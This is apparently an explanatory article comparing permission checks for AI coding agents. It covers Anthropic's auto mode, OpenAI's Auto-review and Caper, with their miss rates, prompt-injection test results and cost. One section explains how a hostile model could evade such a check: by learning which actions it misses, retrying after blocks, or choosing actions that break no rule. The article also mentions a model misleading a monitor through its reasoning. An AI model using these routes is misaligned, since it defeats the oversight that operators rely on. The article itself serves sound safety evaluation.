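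Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. According to Anthropic, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is the more convincing result, because Anthropic could have tuned the check to the attacks it had been given. But Anthropic did not report in its August article how the changes affected the number of harmless actions blocked. A check can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions of every kind, so the drop to 7% alone does not show that the check got better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

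The 7% also can't be read as an improvement on March's 17%, because Apollo's attacks were synthetic and malicious, while the 52 earlier cases were real actions by an agent that was trying to help. An obvious theft of data may well be easier to detect than a well-meant deletion that goes slightly too far.

Anthropic also hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times, with these results:

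| | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models with auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models in auto mode. If these attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again.

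Statisticians correct for this with a number ρ, which is 0 if repeated runs of a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out the same. The 720 runs are then worth about

720/(1 + 9ρ)

independent trials. If ρ is 1, that is only 72, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 4%. If ρ is 0.5, it is 131 trials and a limit of about 2.3%. With no successes at all, the auto mode results contain no information about which value of ρ is right, so a cautious designer would use the 4% figure.

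Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the models in the test. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He thinks auto mode is better than constant prompts, but doubts that any version of it could stop certain attacks that arrive through third-party software packages.

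The test is also weak evidence that the check works, because the models already resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it.

The Codex results show more about what safeguards add, because the attacks succeeded more often there. Auto-review and its sandbox together cut successful attacks by about 70%, from 137 to 42. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic actions caused by prompt injection. The two figures measure different things, since Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. Even so, a buyer who relied on the 99.3% figure would have expected much better protection than Trajectory Labs found.

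### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

The first outside evaluation of auto mode was much less favourable than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request came with a list of the items the user had authorised the agent to touch, and similar items nearby that it had to leave alone. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

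| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 actions that the check examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not examine, and 51 of those were unsafe. Relying on version history to undo such edits makes sense for source code, but less so when the folder contains live records, such as a list of running jobs, because restoring the file may not reverse the effects of the edit. The agent edited the records because the usual command was unavailable, and Ji and colleagues stress that it was not trying to avoid the check.

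The second row of the table is more worrying for the check's design. Among the actions it examined, the check blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it did no better than blocking 30% of actions at random. Part of this comes from how Ji and colleagues counted, because more than half of the wrong blocks were on service restarts, where the agent often retried a blocked command and each attempt counted again. The unsafe actions that the check let through are harder to dismiss.

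The check was stricter when the stakes were higher, as the threshold formula recommends. It missed 74.7% of unsafe actions for requests about live or shared systems, compared with 88.1% for low-risk ones, but wrong blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. When a check cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones, lowering its threshold adds a lot of friction for little extra safety.

Ji and colleagues say that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They wrote requests at the edge of what the user had authorised, where both the agent and the check were most likely to make mistakes, and tested the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It is not known whether the check would now do better on these requests.

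OpenAI's Auto-review has a similar gap between test sets. Trębacz and colleagues found that it refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had also approved. Its measured miss rate is lower than auto mode's, but OpenAI wrote its overeager cases for the test, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions. The sandbox also reduces wrong blocks, because Auto-review doesn't check what happens inside it. In OpenAI's illustrative count, about 7% of actions needed review, so a million harmless actions would lead to about 650 wrong blocks, compared with 4,000 at auto mode's published rate. This reduction is worthwhile only if the sandbox holds nothing valuable.

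### Letting the command run first

A check that reads only the command cannot distinguish some harmless actions from dangerous ones. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command meant to delete a project's temporary files and rebuild the project. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so in one project it deletes only the temporary files, while in another it also deletes the source code.

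The Caper system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no internet access. It records what the command changed, which secrets it read and what it tried to send, then reduces this to a report about 1% as long as the full record. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the workspace and sends the agent the reason.

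Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file it should not touch. They also made a harmless twin of each task, with the same request and command, so any block on a twin was a mistake. The table compares versions of the same approving model.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
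| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With the predicted effects, the model prevented more harm but still blocked most of the harmless twins, because the predictions didn't settle whether an action was harmful. It could distinguish the two when given the observed effects, which moved p in the threshold formula close to 0 for the harmless actions and close to 1 for most of the dangerous ones, so the exact threshold mattered much less.

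When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on the same tasks, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of their harmless counterparts. After they replaced its check with Caper inside Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% and blocking of harmless tasks fell to 2.0%. On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, the replacement reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the check and a Chinese model as the agent, so the comparison between them is fair, but the figures are not Anthropic's own error rates.

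Caper has limits that matter for the worst harms. It cannot undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so it has to block or imitate outside connections during the trial run. It also observes only one run, and a program might behave differently the next time. Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to the system.

### A check tuned to mistakes, against a model that means harm

Auto mode misses 17% of the dangerous actions that well-meaning agents take, which are the kind Anthropic tuned it to catch. A model that intended harm would take a different mix of dangerous actions.

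Suppose there are 100 ways of doing a certain harm, and the check always catches 83 of them and always misses the other 17. An agent that stumbles into one of the 100 at random gets through 17% of the time. A model that knows which 17 the check misses gets through every time. A model that doesn't know, but tries ways at random, has about a 43% chance of getting through within three tries and a 98% chance within 20. Three and 20 are the numbers of blocks after which auto mode stops and turns to the user. Retries make strict checking practical for a well-meaning agent, but they also give a hostile one more chances to get through.

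Auto mode's design offers some protection against a hostile model, because the check never receives the kind of written reasoning that Mythos 5 used to mislead a monitor. Anthropic notes that the check can still catch a model that hides bad intentions if the model's action breaks one of the check's rules. But a capable model would look for actions that break no rule, and those would get through.

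None of the published error rates gives an upper limit on how often this would happen. The 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks comes closest, since people designed those attacks to find the check's weaknesses. But the set of attacks was fixed, so the rate is little guide to how often the check would miss attacks from an opponent who can choose new ones. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

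Auto mode also gives heavy weight to the user's instructions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, tested auto mode on a series of tool calls, and it allowed every call that the user's own message had instructed the agent to make. A user would want this for most requests, but it also lets a careless or malicious user authorise nearly anything outside the category that the check never approves.

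A designer who assumes the worst case can still use such a check to reduce accidents, but cannot assume its 83% success rate would hold against a hostile model.

### Whether strict checking is getting cheaper

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the extra processing that the check requires, and said that it planned to do the same elsewhere. The processing still costs money, but those customers no longer save any by turning the check off. By late November, new terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

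Better evidence also appears to add little cost. Wu and colleagues report that Caper's approving model cost $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same model without the observed effects. If one task in 10,000 would otherwise end in harm and the check prevented two-thirds of those cases, as Caper did on the larger benchmark, the approving model would cost about $290 for each harm prevented.

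When somebody is waiting for the agent, delay is now the larger expense. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, and the trial run added about half a second. If the person's time is worth $60 an hour, that delay costs about six cents per command, three times the fee for a whole task. The same delay costs almost nothing when the agent works overnight, because nobody is waiting.

Designers must also decide when a check should step in. Apollo Research points out that a check which blocks a risky change as soon as it appears will stop a lot of harmless work, while one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to prevent harm. A trial run in a sealed copy of the system avoids this choice for local commands, because the check can examine their effects before they reach the real system. It does not help with an email or a payment, which takes effect the first time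 it is really sent.

In many Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the agent's actions as part of its ordinary requests. If the server fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. This is cautious, but it means a network fault can stop harmless work.
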